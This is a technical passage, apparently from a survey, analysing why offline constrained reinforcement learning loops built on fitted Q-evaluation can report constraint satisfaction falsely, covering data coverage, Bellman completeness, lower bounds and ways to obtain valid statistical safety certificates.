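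No check inside the loop would reveal this. The average regret goes to zero, no stored policy appears better, and the estimated constraint cost is exactly at the limit. Raising the cap B makes no difference, because B multiplies an estimated excess of zero. A safety margin helps only if it is large enough. With a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.10, the loop would return a mixture that is 43% fast, with a true constraint cost of 0.157. The limit would have to drop to 0.064 to make the mixture safe, and choosing that number requires knowing the size of the hidden error.

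More data from the same controller would not help either. Ten times as many rows without the dangerous speed would give the same 0.12 and make it look more precise. The example is consistent with Theorem 4.2, because β_μ and fast's own coefficient are both infinite here, which makes the bound infinite.

The direction of the error depends on what the regression assigns to states and actions without data. A table keeps its starting values for them. On the frozen lake, reaching the goal has a cost of −1 and falling into a hole has a constraint cost of +1, so a starting value of zero overestimates the cost of unexplored routes to the goal and underestimates the constraint cost of unexplored holes. Le and colleagues start from a random function, and a neural network extrapolates to states and actions without data, which can err in either direction.

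An engineer who can identify the missing entries can fill them with the worst possible cost. If fast reaches the bend with a discounted probability of 0.20 and its expected cost from there is 0.9, the bend accounts for the 0.18. With the missing entry set to 1, FQE estimates G(fast) as 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. The loop then returns a mixture with 18.5% fast, which has a true constraint cost of 0.096 and an objective cost of 0.526, only 0.006 above the optimum. The increase is small because fast meets just one gap in the data. It would be much larger for a policy that often reaches state-action pairs missing from the log.

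When there are few states, missing entries are easy to find. FQE looks up Q(x′,π(x′)) for every logged next state x′, so a program can count the logged rows with that state and action. A count of zero at a state the policy can reach would have exposed the bend. Counting does not detect rare outcomes of actions that are common in the log. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, 100 rows with that action have a 37% chance of containing no accident. When states are camera images, almost none occurs twice, so the engineer needs a measure of similarity before counting.

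### Which policies the log has to cover

Safety depends on the evaluation errors of the policies in the mixture. The error in Ĝ(π̂) is the average of these errors, weighted by each policy's share. In the example, fast has an error of 0.18 and a share of 71%, which accounts for the whole violation of 0.129. A poorly covered policy that appeared in one round out of a thousand would add at most 0.001 if constraint costs lie between 0 and 1. Only underestimates are dangerous, because the mixture is safer than estimated when its constraint cost is overestimated.

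For near-optimality, the log has to cover more policies. The mixture's objective cost must not be underestimated, which again depends on how well the log covers the mixture's members. The lower value must not be overestimated, which depends on two other policies: the best response π̃, which FQE has to evaluate correctly, and the comparator π*, which FQI has to be able to match.

If the log doesn't cover the comparator, the loop can miss a better solution. Suppose a third policy, a shortcut, has C = 0.30 and G = 0.05, but the log has no rows for its key action. If extrapolation puts its objective cost at 0.70, FQI never returns it. The loop still settles on the mixture with 20% fast, which has an objective cost of 0.52 and an estimated gap of zero. This mixture is safe, but the shortcut also meets the limit, and its objective cost is 0.22 lower. With λ̂ = 1.6, the shortcut's Lagrangian is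 0.30 − 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.22, so the true gap is 0.52 − 0.22 = 0.30.

| Conclusion | Policies the log has to cover | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture meets the limits | Members, for the constraint costs | Constraint cost too low |
| The mixture's cost is as estimated | Members, for the objective | Objective cost too low |
| No policy within the limits is much cheaper | Best response and comparator, for both kinds of cost | Lagrangian too high |

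FQI can fail to return the true best response even when the log covers that policy perfectly. In the unlogged-hazard example, at λ = 5, the best response is the safe policy, which has a Lagrangian of 0.35 and is perfectly covered. FQI instead returns the fast policy, because it estimates that policy's Lagrangian as 0.30 when the true value is 1.20. Minimising the estimated Lagrangian favours policies whose Lagrangian is underestimated, so the log must also cover any policy that might look better than it is. Because this could be any policy, analyses of FQI usually assume that the log covers all of them.

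### Guarantees when the log covers only the optimal policy

Some newer algorithms need much less data coverage. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) gives an algorithm for problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. When the data cover an optimal policy, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the optimum. The paper lists the 2019 method among those without a guarantee under such partial coverage. As printed, the paper's coverage assumption bounds the density ratio only at state-action pairs that appear in the data, so in the tabular case it also needs the condition that the optimal policy visits no other pairs.

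Ko and colleagues extend this kind of result to general regression classes. They attribute the difficulty to the weight update, which requires an estimate of the current policy's constraint costs. The loop goes through many policies before reaching the solution, and the logged data may not cover them. An error in the cost estimate for any of these policies moves the weights in the wrong direction.

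Their algorithm estimates the Lagrangian as a weighted average over the logged data instead of evaluating each intermediate policy by FQE. The weight w(x,a) on each logged state-action pair is meant to represent how often the policy visits that pair relative to how often the pair appears in the data. No weight may exceed C*, an upper bound on the density ratio of an optimal policy. The algorithm adjusts the weights w together with the policy, a Q-function and the penalty weights λ, and returns a policy drawn at random from those of all rounds.

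With high probability, that policy's shortfall from the optimum and its violation of each limit are both at most of order

C* √(log(size of the classes/δ)/n),

with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The required data grow with the square of C*, whereas Theorem 4.2 has only the first power of β_μ. But C* concerns one policy and β_μ concerns all of them, so C* can be 4 on a log for which β_μ is close to a million.

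Adding a third policy to the fast/safe problem shows the benefit. Suppose the log covers fast and safe completely, and a reckless policy has C = 0.10 and G = 0.50, of which 0.42 comes from unlogged hazards. FQE would estimate its constraint cost as 0.08, below the limit of 0.10. Because reckless would appear to have a low C and meet the limit, the 2019 loop would reduce the penalty weight to zero and return reckless with an estimated gap near zero, even though its true constraint cost is five times the limit. The optimal mixture is still 20% fast and 80% safe, and the log covers it, so Ko and colleagues' guarantee applies under their other assumptions, however dangerous the reckless policy is.

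Those other assumptions are substantial. The learner must know a Slater margin, the class of weights must contain the density ratio of an optimal policy, and the Q-function class must contain the true value functions of every policy in the policy class. Ko and colleagues show that it is not enough for the Q-function class to contain only the optimal value functions. They construct a problem in which the classes contain an optimal policy, its visit frequencies and the optimal value function for every choice of penalty weights, but an exact saddle point over those classes has a suboptimal policy. The gap over those classes is therefore zero at a suboptimal policy, even without sampling error.

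The learner also has to know C*, which depends on where an unknown optimal policy goes. The guarantee does not apply to the original unlogged-hazard example either, because the optimal mixture there uses fast 20% of the time and so visits the unlogged bend, which makes C* infinite.

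## Bellman completeness and what can replace it

FQE can return a wrong estimate even when the log covers every state and action a policy visits. Each round fits a function from a fixed regression class F, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given size. If the exact target lies outside F, the regression can only approximate it, and the next round computes its targets from that approximation.

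### Definitions

As before, T^πf is the result of one exact Bellman update of f under π. F is realizable for π if it contains the true Q-function:

Q^π ∈ F.

F is Bellman complete for π if no update leaves the class:

T^πf ∈ F for every f in F.

The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance between an update and the nearest function in the class:

d_F = sup_{f∈F} inf_{h∈F} ‖h − T^πf‖.

For FQE, Le and colleagues measure this distance as a root mean square over the states and actions that π visits. For FQI, they use the update that takes the minimum over next actions, and they average over the logged data instead.

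If F is closed, completeness implies realizability, because repeated exact updates stay in F and converge to Q^π. Realizability does not imply completeness, and an estimate can be badly wrong when only realizability holds.

### A two-state example

In a two-state example, a policy starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there. Every step has a constraint cost of 0.03 and γ = 0.9, so the true discounted cost from either state is 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.30. Coverage is good because half of the logged rows come from each state, so the policy's visit frequency in either state is at most twice that in the log.

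The regression fits a single number d. Its estimate is 0.30 + d in state 1 and 0.30 + 2d in state 2, so the truth is in the class, at d = 0. Both states lead to state 2, so the exact update for any d is

0.03 + 0.9 × (0.30 + 2d) = 0.30 + 1.8d

in both states. Unless d is zero, this function is outside the class, which has no function with the same non-zero shift in both states. Least squares picks the d′ that minimises (d′ − 1.8d)² + (2d′ − 1.8d)², which is d′ = 1.08d. Each round therefore makes the error 8% larger.

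| Round | d | Estimate in state 1 | Estimate in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 10 | −0.108 | 0.192 | 0.084 |
| 20 | −0.233 | 0.067 | −0.166 |
| 50 | −2.345 | −2.045 | −4.390 |

Negative estimates are clearly wrong, since constraint costs cannot be negative. An engineer might therefore restrict the class to functions with values between 0 and 1. FQE then settles at d = −0.15 from the same start and estimates the policy's cost as 0.15, half the true value. From any start with d above zero, it settles at d = 0.35 and estimates the cost as 0.65. Running FQE from several starts would reveal this failure.

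But FQE can also converge to the same wrong estimate from different starts. With γ = 0.83 and a cost of 0.051 per step, the true cost is again 0.30, and d shrinks by a factor of 1.2 × 0.83 = 0.996 per round, so FQE converges. Suppose the step costs vary at random and happen to average 0.050 in the log, about 2% too low. Each round then also subtracts 0.0006 from d, which converges to −0.0006/0.004 = −0.15 from every start. The estimate is again 0.15, half the true cost, while a table with one entry per state would give 0.050/0.17 = 0.294.

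Suppose this policy is the fast policy from the fast/safe problem, with a true constraint cost of 0.30, a limit of 0.10 and B = 10. If FQE estimates that cost as 0.15 and everything else correctly, the estimated Lagrangians cross at λ = 4. Provided FQI ranks the policies by the same estimates, the loop settles at 50% fast, with an estimated constraint cost of 0.10 and an estimated gap of zero. But the true constraint cost is 0.175 and the true gap is 0.75. The log has no missing rows here, unlike in the unlogged-hazard example.

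### Why a larger class may not help

Le and colleagues write that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make the inherent Bellman error arbitrarily small. This is true in the limit, but adding functions to a class can also increase the error. In the example, the class that contains only the true Q-function is complete, because an update leaves that function unchanged. Adding the function with d = −0.05 makes the class incomplete, because that function's update is 0.21 in both states and the class does not contain the result. The class is complete again when it contains every function on the two states.

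Adding functions to the class can improve its best fit to Q^π and never worsens it. But it can break Bellman completeness, because the class must also contain the Bellman update of every added function. A class large enough to be complete may also require far more data.

### Why the gap gives no warning

Le and colleagues note that estimating the inherent Bellman error is impossible in general. The difficulty is that each row of the log records only one next state. Suppose every state in the log occurs once, half the regression targets are 0, the other half are 1, and the best fit in the class is 0.5 everywhere. If each action leads to a target of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the exact update is 0.5 everywhere and the fit is perfect. If outcomes are deterministic, the exact update is 0 in half the states and 1 in the others, and the fit is off by 0.5 everywhere. The mean squared loss is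 0.25 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

If a richer regression predicts held-out targets better, it reveals a misfit, but failing to find such a regression doesn't prove that there is no misfit. The estimated gap contains even less information than the regression loss, because the algorithm computes the gap only from the final FQE values.

### What the loop requires

In each round the loop evaluates two policies, π_t and π̃, on the objective and each of the m constraints, so FQE needs 2(m + 1) completeness conditions per round. FQI needs two more, one for the cost c + λ_t·g and one for c + λ̂·g. With two constraints, the total is eight conditions per round, or 8,000 over 1,000 rounds.

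Many of these conditions overlap. If F is a linear class that contains c and every constraint cost, it also contains c + λ·g for every λ, so the only remaining requirement is that the expected next value of each function in F is also in F. For FQE, this must hold for every policy that FQI might return, and those policies are not known in advance. All the conditions hold when the costs and transition probabilities are linear in the features, because the expected next value of any function is then linear in the features.

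Le and colleagues assume in their end-to-end result, Theorem 4.4, that the inherent errors are zero. As worded, the assumption covers FQE only for the policies that the algorithm returns. It does not cover π̃, even though the lower value of the gap depends on FQE's estimate for π̃.

Without Bellman completeness, the guarantee weakens quickly. At γ = 0.95, the error bound in Theorem 4.2 multiplies 2d_F by about 87, even with the most favourable coverage coefficient. An inherent Bellman error d_F of 0.001 therefore allows an evaluation error ε_E of 0.17. With B = 10, the allowance for evaluation error in the duality gap, 2(1+B)ε_E, would be 3.8.

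### Coverage and realizability are not enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can, in general, avoid completeness and rely on coverage and realizability alone. The construction uses rewards, but it works equally well with constraint costs.

The agent makes one real decision, in the start state. Action 1 leads to a state with a known cost. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of a huge set of intermediate states. From there the agent moves either to X, which costs 1 per step forever, or to Y, which costs nothing. The other intermediate states are unreachable and lead to Z or Y. The log covers all the intermediate states equally but has no row that starts in Z, so it does not show Z's cost.

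| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a state in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from a state outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Action 2 costs twice as much in world B as in world A, but the logged moves have the same frequencies in both. Telling the worlds apart requires seeing the same intermediate states repeatedly, which is rare when there are many of them. Z's cost is 1/3 in world A and 1 in world B, which gives every intermediate state in a world the same value. A class of two functions therefore contains the true Q-function of every policy in both worlds. No policy visits any state and action more than 16 times as often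 as the log does. Even so, the number of transitions that any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If the limit lies between the two possible costs of action 2, no algorithm can reliably determine from a smaller log whether action 2 is safe.

The two-function class is not complete, because applying world B's update to world A's Q-function gives one value inside the hidden subset and another outside it. A complete class would need a function for every possible subset, and the number of subsets is exponential in the number of states.

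The log in the first construction includes unreachable states, which no real controller could have recorded. Foster and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which the log comes from a mixture of policies. The required sample is then either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the density ratio or the horizon. Both constructions need random transitions. With deterministic transitions, there is no noise to hide a misfit, and Foster and colleagues note that minimising the Bellman error works under coverage and realizability alone.

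Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove an exponential lower bound on the number of samples needed under a weaker kind of coverage. Even when the data cover every direction of a d-dimensional feature space as evenly as possible and every policy's Q-function is linear in the features, evaluating any policy over H steps can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

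Each step in their construction has one special state that is missing from the log. Its features are the sum of those of d/2 logged states, divided by √(d/2). Values are linear in the features, so its value is √(d/2) times theirs. Over H steps, this multiplies any error in the last step's rewards by (d/2)^{H/2}. With d = 20 and H = 10, an average reward of 0.00001 at the end becomes a value of 1 at the start, and detecting that reward takes around 10¹⁰ samples. The density ratio is infinite at the special states because the log doesn't contain them. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on feature coverage, while Foster and colleagues' result applies even when density ratios are small.

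Replacing completeness therefore requires another assumption, such as stronger coverage. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm that needs only realizability if the ratio P(x′|x,a)/μ(x′) is bounded for every possible transition. This condition is rarely practical with many states. If transitions are deterministic, for example, the ratio is 1/μ(x′), which is huge for any next state that is rare in the log.

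### Weighting FQE by the policy's visits

The occupancy-weighted version of FQE changes only the regression weights. Van der Laan and Kallus attribute the instability to a mismatch between least squares, which keeps errors small on average over the log, and the Bellman update, which shrinks them on average over the states and actions that the policy π visits. Their method gives each row the weight w = d_β/μ, where d_β is the discounted distribution of visits when π starts from the logged states, with a discount β between γ² and 1. For a closed convex class, each exact weighted round then multiplies the distance to a unique fixed point by at most γ/√β.

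In the two-state example with β = γ = 0.9, state 1 gets 5% of the total weight and state 2 gets 95%. The update becomes d′ = 0.912d instead of 1.08d, which is within the guaranteed factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949. Starting from d = −0.05, the estimate after 50 rounds is 0.2995. In the version with γ = 0.83 and slightly wrong costs, weighting with β = 0.83 gives an estimate of about 0.297 instead of 0.15.

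The bound no longer contains the inherent Bellman error. With exact weights and unlimited data, the error is at most

1/(1 − γ/√β) × the distance from Q^π to the nearest function in F.

At β = γ = 0.9 the multiplier is about 19.5. The distances are averages over d_β, so the error at the start of an episode can be larger, up to √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large in the example, where the start state has 5% of the weight.

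In practice, the engineer has to estimate the weights, which adds an error that depends on the product of the weight error and the Bellman misfit. If F contains Q^π, the added error can shrink faster than the weight error. The full guarantee requires coverage and a second regression class that contains the policy's density ratio. It does not apply to standard neural networks of fixed width, because they do not form a convex class. In simulations of a pole-balancing task, learned weights reduced the average error from 6.000 to 5.148 and improved the estimate in 44 of 50 data sets.

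In the constrained loop, weighting would remove the part of ε_E that comes from incompleteness. The density ratio depends on the policy but not on the cost, so each policy would need only one set of weights for the objective and all the constraints. But FQI has no single target policy from which to compute the weights, so the best-response shortfall ε_I would still depend on completeness.

### The primal-dual-critic algorithm

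For problems without constraints, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) replaces completeness with the assumption that a second class contains the density ratio of a near-optimal policy. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to constraints and use neither FQI nor FQE. In each round, their algorithm adjusts the policy gradually and sets λ to the weights that penalise the current policy most. A critic estimates each Q-function by choosing an f in F that makes

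max_{w∈W} |average of w(x,a) · (f(x,a) − g − γf(x′,π(x′)))|

small, where the average runs over the log and W is a class of weights. A further term biases the choice in a direction that the proof needs. Because the expression does not square the residual, noise from random next states averages out. The true Q-function has an expected residual of zero at every state and action, so it passes the test for every w, whether or not updates of other functions stay in F.

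The theorem assumes a known Slater margin φ, a log that covers every candidate policy, and a class F that contains their Q-functions for the objective and all constraints. W must contain the density ratio of an optimal policy. Both the suboptimality and the violation are then of order ε when the number of transitions is of order

C² log(size of the classes/δ)/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²),

where C bounds the root-mean-square density ratio.

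This bound has no inherent Bellman error term, so more data would shrink the true gap towards zero. But the near-saddle-point guarantee for the returned mixture holds only relative to policies whose density ratios are in W, and a policy outside that set could have a much lower cost. If W does not contain the optimal policy's density ratio, the algorithm can still compete with the policies whose ratios are in W, but the sample size then grows like 1/ε⁴.

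The proof also has a weak point in how it estimates the current policy's constraint costs, which the algorithm needs to choose λ. Hong and colleagues assume an evaluation method whose error shrinks like 1/√n under coverage and realizability alone, but Foster and colleagues' lower bounds imply that no such method exists in general. The error of the method that Hong and colleagues cite as an example also scales with an "incompleteness factor", which measures the mismatch between F and its Bellman updates.

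A stronger assumption would fix this, namely that W contains the density ratio of every policy the loop produces. When w is the density ratio of π, the expected weighted residual equals (1 − γ) times the error in the estimated cost of π, so a small residual would bound ε_E directly. In the lower-bound construction, however, W would have to be enormous, because the density ratio for action 2 is different for each possible hidden subset.

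In their experiments, Hong and colleagues let W contain every function between zero and a fixed bound. The maximum then separates positive from negative residuals, so noise no longer averages out. Their algorithm did better than the 2019 method on small random problems with 10 states and 5 actions. But on four simulated robot tasks, its average constraint cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit.

### Calibration with a small on-policy sample

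*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) corrects a finished value estimate instead of changing the regression. The method needs a small on-policy sample, collected by running the policy under evaluation. The earlier Bellman calibration method groups states by predicted value and replaces the predictions in each group with the average of their Bellman targets. It cannot separate states with the same prediction but different errors. Morimura's method uses the on-policy sample to train a model of the prediction error, then groups the logged states by that model's output and repeatedly adds one correction per group.

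In the two-state example, suppose FQE has settled on 0.15 for state 1 and 0 for state 2. The one-step errors are 0.03 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.15 = −0.12 in state 1 and 0.03 in state 2. The true error in state 1 is +0.15, so adding the one-step error to the estimate would make it worse. The one-step errors can still be used to group states, because they put the two states in separate groups. With that grouping, repeated corrections converge slowly to 0.30 in both states. After three iterations, the default in Morimura's experiments, the estimate for state 1 would be only 0.08.

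The corrected estimates form a class that is closed under the grouped update, so the bound does not assume completeness for the original class. The bound's main terms are the error remaining within groups, a sampling error of order √(groups/n) up to logarithms, and a term that shrinks like γᴷ over K iterations. The method also requires the log to contain every action the policy takes, and its bound includes errors in the importance weights and in a fitted model of costs and transitions.

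Bellman incompleteness is a problem again if the error model is trained on one-step errors, as it was in the experiments. The bound on the error within groups then includes an inherent Bellman error for functions of the model's output, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², which is 380 at γ = 0.95. Training on complete episode costs avoids this term but requires observing episodes to the end. On a synthetic problem with 100 on-policy and 5,000 logged transitions, the method reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.429 to 0.364, while ordinary Bellman calibration increased it to 0.451.

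Using this inside the constrained loop would require running two new policies every round, some of which may break the limits. After the loop stops, an engineer could calibrate the constraint estimates of the mixture's members, and those for π̃ if the lower value matters. But anyone who can run the mixture can average its constraint costs over a few episodes, which gives an unbiased estimate without any regression class. With 100 episodes and costs between 0 and 1, that average is within 0.14 of the true value with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. Calibration is worthwhile only if it gives a more accurate estimate from the same episodes.

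## Whether the estimate can serve as a statistical certificate

An engineer cannot know the evaluation error ε_E from the log alone, but a safety certificate has to be computable. It is a number U, calculated from the log, for which

P(G(π̂) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π̂ is the policy that the algorithm actually returns and the probability is over the logs that the earlier controller might have produced. With δ = 0.05, at most one log in twenty would give a U below the true constraint cost.

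The estimated gap is a point estimate with no margin of error, so a value of 0.01 is reported the same way whether the log holds a hundred episodes or a million. Le and colleagues call FQE "responsible for certifying constraint satisfaction", but in their algorithm it outputs one number per cost and no interval. Adding an interval to each estimate would not be enough to certify the result, because FQI learns the policies from the same log that FQE uses to evaluate them, and FQE's estimates also decide when the loop stops.

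### Choosing a policy by its estimate

Suppose that 20 policies all have a true constraint cost of 0.12, above the limit of τ = 0.10, and that FQE's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Each policy has a 16% chance of an estimate at or below the limit, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. The lowest of the 20 estimates averages 0.083, so an engineer who picks the policy with the lowest estimate will usually see a value well below the limit. FQE is unbiased for each policy, and the bias in the selected estimate comes entirely from choosing the lowest one.

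A confidence bound for a single policy helps only partly. The usual 95% upper bound adds 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate. If all 20 policies have costs just above 0.10, each has a 5% chance of passing this test, and at least one passes 64% of the time. A union bound, which adds up the error probabilities, fixes this by allowing each policy an error rate of only 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but safe policies then fail the test more often.

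| Test | Highest estimate that passes | At least one of 20 passes, all at 0.12 | At least one of 20 passes, all just above 0.10 | One given policy at 0.05 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 0.100 | 97% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 95% bound for one policy | 0.067 | 8% | 64% | 80% |
| 95% bound for all 20 | 0.044 | 0.1% | 5% | 38% |

The constrained loop also selects policies by their estimates, since FQI returns the policy with the lowest estimated cost on the log. Le and colleagues advise an operator who wants a single policy to pick the mixture's best member by its FQE estimates. Averaging over the mixture would cancel independent errors, but if FQI returns the same policy in many rounds, FQE makes much the same error each time because it uses the same log.

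### How the 2019 proof handles the policies

Theorem 4.2 bounds FQE's error for one fixed policy with probability 1 − δ. To prove their end-to-end result, Le and colleagues apply such a bound to the policy π_t from every round, average the T inequalities, and again state the result with probability 1 − δ. Averaging requires all T inequalities to hold at once, but the union bound guarantees this only with probability 1 − Tδ, which falls to zero after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. The required sample size contains log(K(m+1)/δ), which accounts for K regressions and m + 1 costs but not for T rounds.

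For the constraints, the proof treats π̂ as a single policy drawn at random from the T members. If each member's estimate is accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, so is the estimate of the member drawn. But the theorem is about G(π̂), the average over all members. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction f of the estimates are badly wrong, the average can be off by an extra f. The guarantee for each member limits the expected fraction of bad estimates to δ, so by Markov's inequality the fraction reaches f with probability at most δ/f. With δ = 0.01, the extra error is below 0.1 with probability at least 90%, but 0.1 is as large as the whole constraint limit on the frozen lake.

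Replacing δ by δ/T fixes the arithmetic and requires few extra samples, because the sample size depends on T only through a logarithm. With 830 rounds, K = 50, one constraint and a regression class of dimension 10, the sample size calculated earlier for an error of 0.01 rises by about 3%. But this fix still assumes that the logged data did not influence the choice of policies. In the example with 20 policies, the engineer returns only one, so correcting for the number of policies returned has no effect. The correction has to count every policy that FQI could have returned.

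The proof for FQE has a similar weakness. It bounds the error of regression k as if Q_{k−1} were fixed, even though the previous regression fitted it to the same rows. The lemma behind this step also assumes independent samples, but consecutive transitions in an episode are dependent.

A uniform bound, which holds for every policy and every Q-function in the class at once, would solve the data-reuse problem. The frozen lake has 64 squares and four actions, so there are 4⁶⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ deterministic policies. Covering all of them with a bound like Hoeffding's raises the log term from log(1/δ) = 3.0 to log(4⁶⁴/δ) = 91.7, so the same margin requires about 31 times as much data. The uniform bound also holds in every round, so repeated checks need no further correction.

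Uniform bounds require far more data for neural networks. The capacity measure that Le and colleagues cite grows like WL log W for a network with W weights and L layers. Up to a constant, a network with 10,000 weights and four layers has a capacity of about 370,000, while the car-racing log contains 94,000 transitions.

### A held-out safety test

Splitting the log avoids having to count policies. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a general design of this kind, in which the algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a single candidate and the other part only to test it. If the test cannot show with the required confidence that the candidate meets every constraint, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

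For the constrained loop, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the log by whole episodes, because transitions within an episode are dependent.
2. Run the entire loop on the training part, including any tuning of B, ω and the regression class.
3. On the test part, compute an upper confidence bound on each constraint cost of the returned mixture.
4. Return the mixture only if every bound is at or below its limit.

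The test episodes do not influence the mixture, so a bound for one fixed policy is valid. Testing several constraints requires no correction, because a mixture that violates a constraint can pass all the tests only if it passes the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ.

Repeated tests need a correction. An engineer who changes the regression class after a failed test and then tests again on the same episodes is again using the estimate to choose. Testing after every round of the loop is easier to correct for. If the test result is used only to end the loop, the training split alone determines the sequence of mixtures, and a union bound over rounds is enough. Allowing round t an error rate of 0.6δ/t² keeps the total below δ however long the loop runs. By round 830, however, the margin is 5.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for a single test, so testing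 once at the end is usually better.

Thomas and colleagues tested their design on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not be more common than under the initial policy. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that broke this constraint, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data. An algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar in its objective often broke the constraint.

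They also ran Fairlearn on student records, and it produced unfair classifiers under at least one of five definitions of fairness. Fairlearn uses nearly the same stopping rule as the constrained loop, so this result is direct evidence that stopping at a small gap does not replace a test on new data.

Whether a policy passes can depend on the choice of confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent episodes and a known range, whereas Student's t-test assumes that averages are close to normally distributed. Suppose that frozen-lake episodes last at most 14 steps, and that the earlier controller picks the learned policy's action with probability 0.9 at each step. Importance sampling gives a 14-step episode a weight of 1/0.9¹⁴ = 4.4 if it matches the learned policy throughout, and zero otherwise. With half of the 5,000 logged episodes in the test part, Hoeffding's 95% margin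 is 0.107, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, so no policy could pass. For a policy with a constraint cost of 0.05, the t-test's margin is only about 0.015, and the policy would almost always pass.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable in longer episodes because fewer of them match the learned policy throughout. Episodes in the car-racing log average about 63 transitions, so at the same rate of agreement, only about two of the 1,500 would match. FQE can still give an estimate because it can combine pieces of different episodes, but the test then needs a confidence interval for FQE.

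### Confidence intervals for FQE

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) obtains such an interval by resampling the log. The method draws as many episodes as the log contains, with replacement, reruns FQE on them, and records the new estimate minus the original. After many repetitions, the distribution of these differences approximates the distribution of FQE's error. If q is the 5th percentile of the differences (normally negative), then Ĝ(π) − q is a 95% upper bound on G(π).

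Bootstrapping fitted Q evaluation by resampling whole episodes gives confidence intervals for a policy's value, and their coverage provably approaches the stated level as the logged dataset grows. The proof requires a linear regression class that is complete for the policy, data that cover every direction of the feature space, and a policy chosen in advance. In a grid-world experiment with 10 episodes, the 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and the method's developers recommend it for more than about 50 episodes. The intervals were much narrower than those from concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. Resampling individual transitions gave a badly wrong error distribution. The method also appeared to work with neural networks on a simulated sepsis task, although the proof does not cover neural networks.

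For a mixture, the bootstrap should re-evaluate every member on each resample and average the results, because the members' errors are correlated. If the error of each of 20 members has a standard deviation of 0.02, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.0045 when the errors are independent, but 0.018 when each pair has a correlation of 0.8. Hao and colleagues show that the estimates for several fixed policies are jointly normal in large samples, which justifies this approach.

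Evaluating 830 members a hundred times each would be slow. A linear program over the stored policies, like the one in Fairlearn, can find a mixture with at most m + 1 members. The engineer has to run the program on the training part to keep the test valid.

The bootstrap measures only the error that varies from one log to another. If the log has no rows for a dangerous action, neither does any resample, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. An error caused by an incomplete regression class also carries over to every resample.

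Other methods relax some of these assumptions or address a different question. Wang and colleagues prove that FQE's value estimate can converge at the rate 1/√n even when the Q-function converges more slowly, so accurate estimates are not limited to linear classes, but they give no interval. *PERRY* (2025) uses auxiliary data alongside the log and reports valid 95% intervals from its DR-PPI method in every domain tested.

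*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) tests 90% conformal intervals with data from the target policy and with data from another policy. Conformal methods usually predict the outcome of a future episode rather than bound the expected cost. If an episode costs 0 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest, a 90% prediction interval can contain only zero, although the expected cost is 0.5.

### Using the whole log

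Splitting the data leaves less of it for both learning and testing. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compares splitting with two methods that use every observation, for problems with one decision per person. One applies a union bound to all candidate policies. The paper's experiment on text messages had 2,949 candidates and two outcomes to protect. At δ = 0.1, the main term in the paper's finite-sample margin is 1.8 times as wide for 2,949 candidates as for one. Testing a single candidate on half of the data would widen that term by a factor of only 1.4, but the candidate would also be chosen using only half of the data.

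Cho and colleagues' method adds random noise to the selection, so that changing one observation multiplies the probability of any selection by at most e^ε. This limits how much the choice can depend on chance errors in the data, and a slightly stricter confidence level compensates for the remaining dependence. With the noise setting in their experiments, an overall error rate of 10% requires bounds calculated at an error rate of about 8%. They report no unsafe selections on the text-message data, and detection rates up to 300% higher than those of the alternatives.

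The guarantee does not directly apply to the constrained loop. It assumes a single decision with known logging probabilities and relies on the added noise. FQI adds no noise and picks the action with the lowest fitted value, so one changed transition can alter the policy.

### An upper confidence bound on the gap

The upper value of the gap concerns one known mixture. If C⁺ and G⁺ are upper confidence bounds on its costs that hold together, then

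U_max = C⁺ + B · max(0, max_i [G_i⁺ − τ_i])

is an upper confidence bound on the largest L(π̂,λ). This takes m + 1 bounds, all for the same mixture.

The lower value is the minimum of L(π,λ̂) over all policies, so a valid lower bound ℓ must satisfy L(π,λ̂) ≥ ℓ for every π, including policies that FQI never returned. An FQE interval for π̃ gives a lower bound only on L(π̃,λ̂), and another policy may have a lower Lagrangian. With a valid ℓ, the gap is at most U_max − ℓ.

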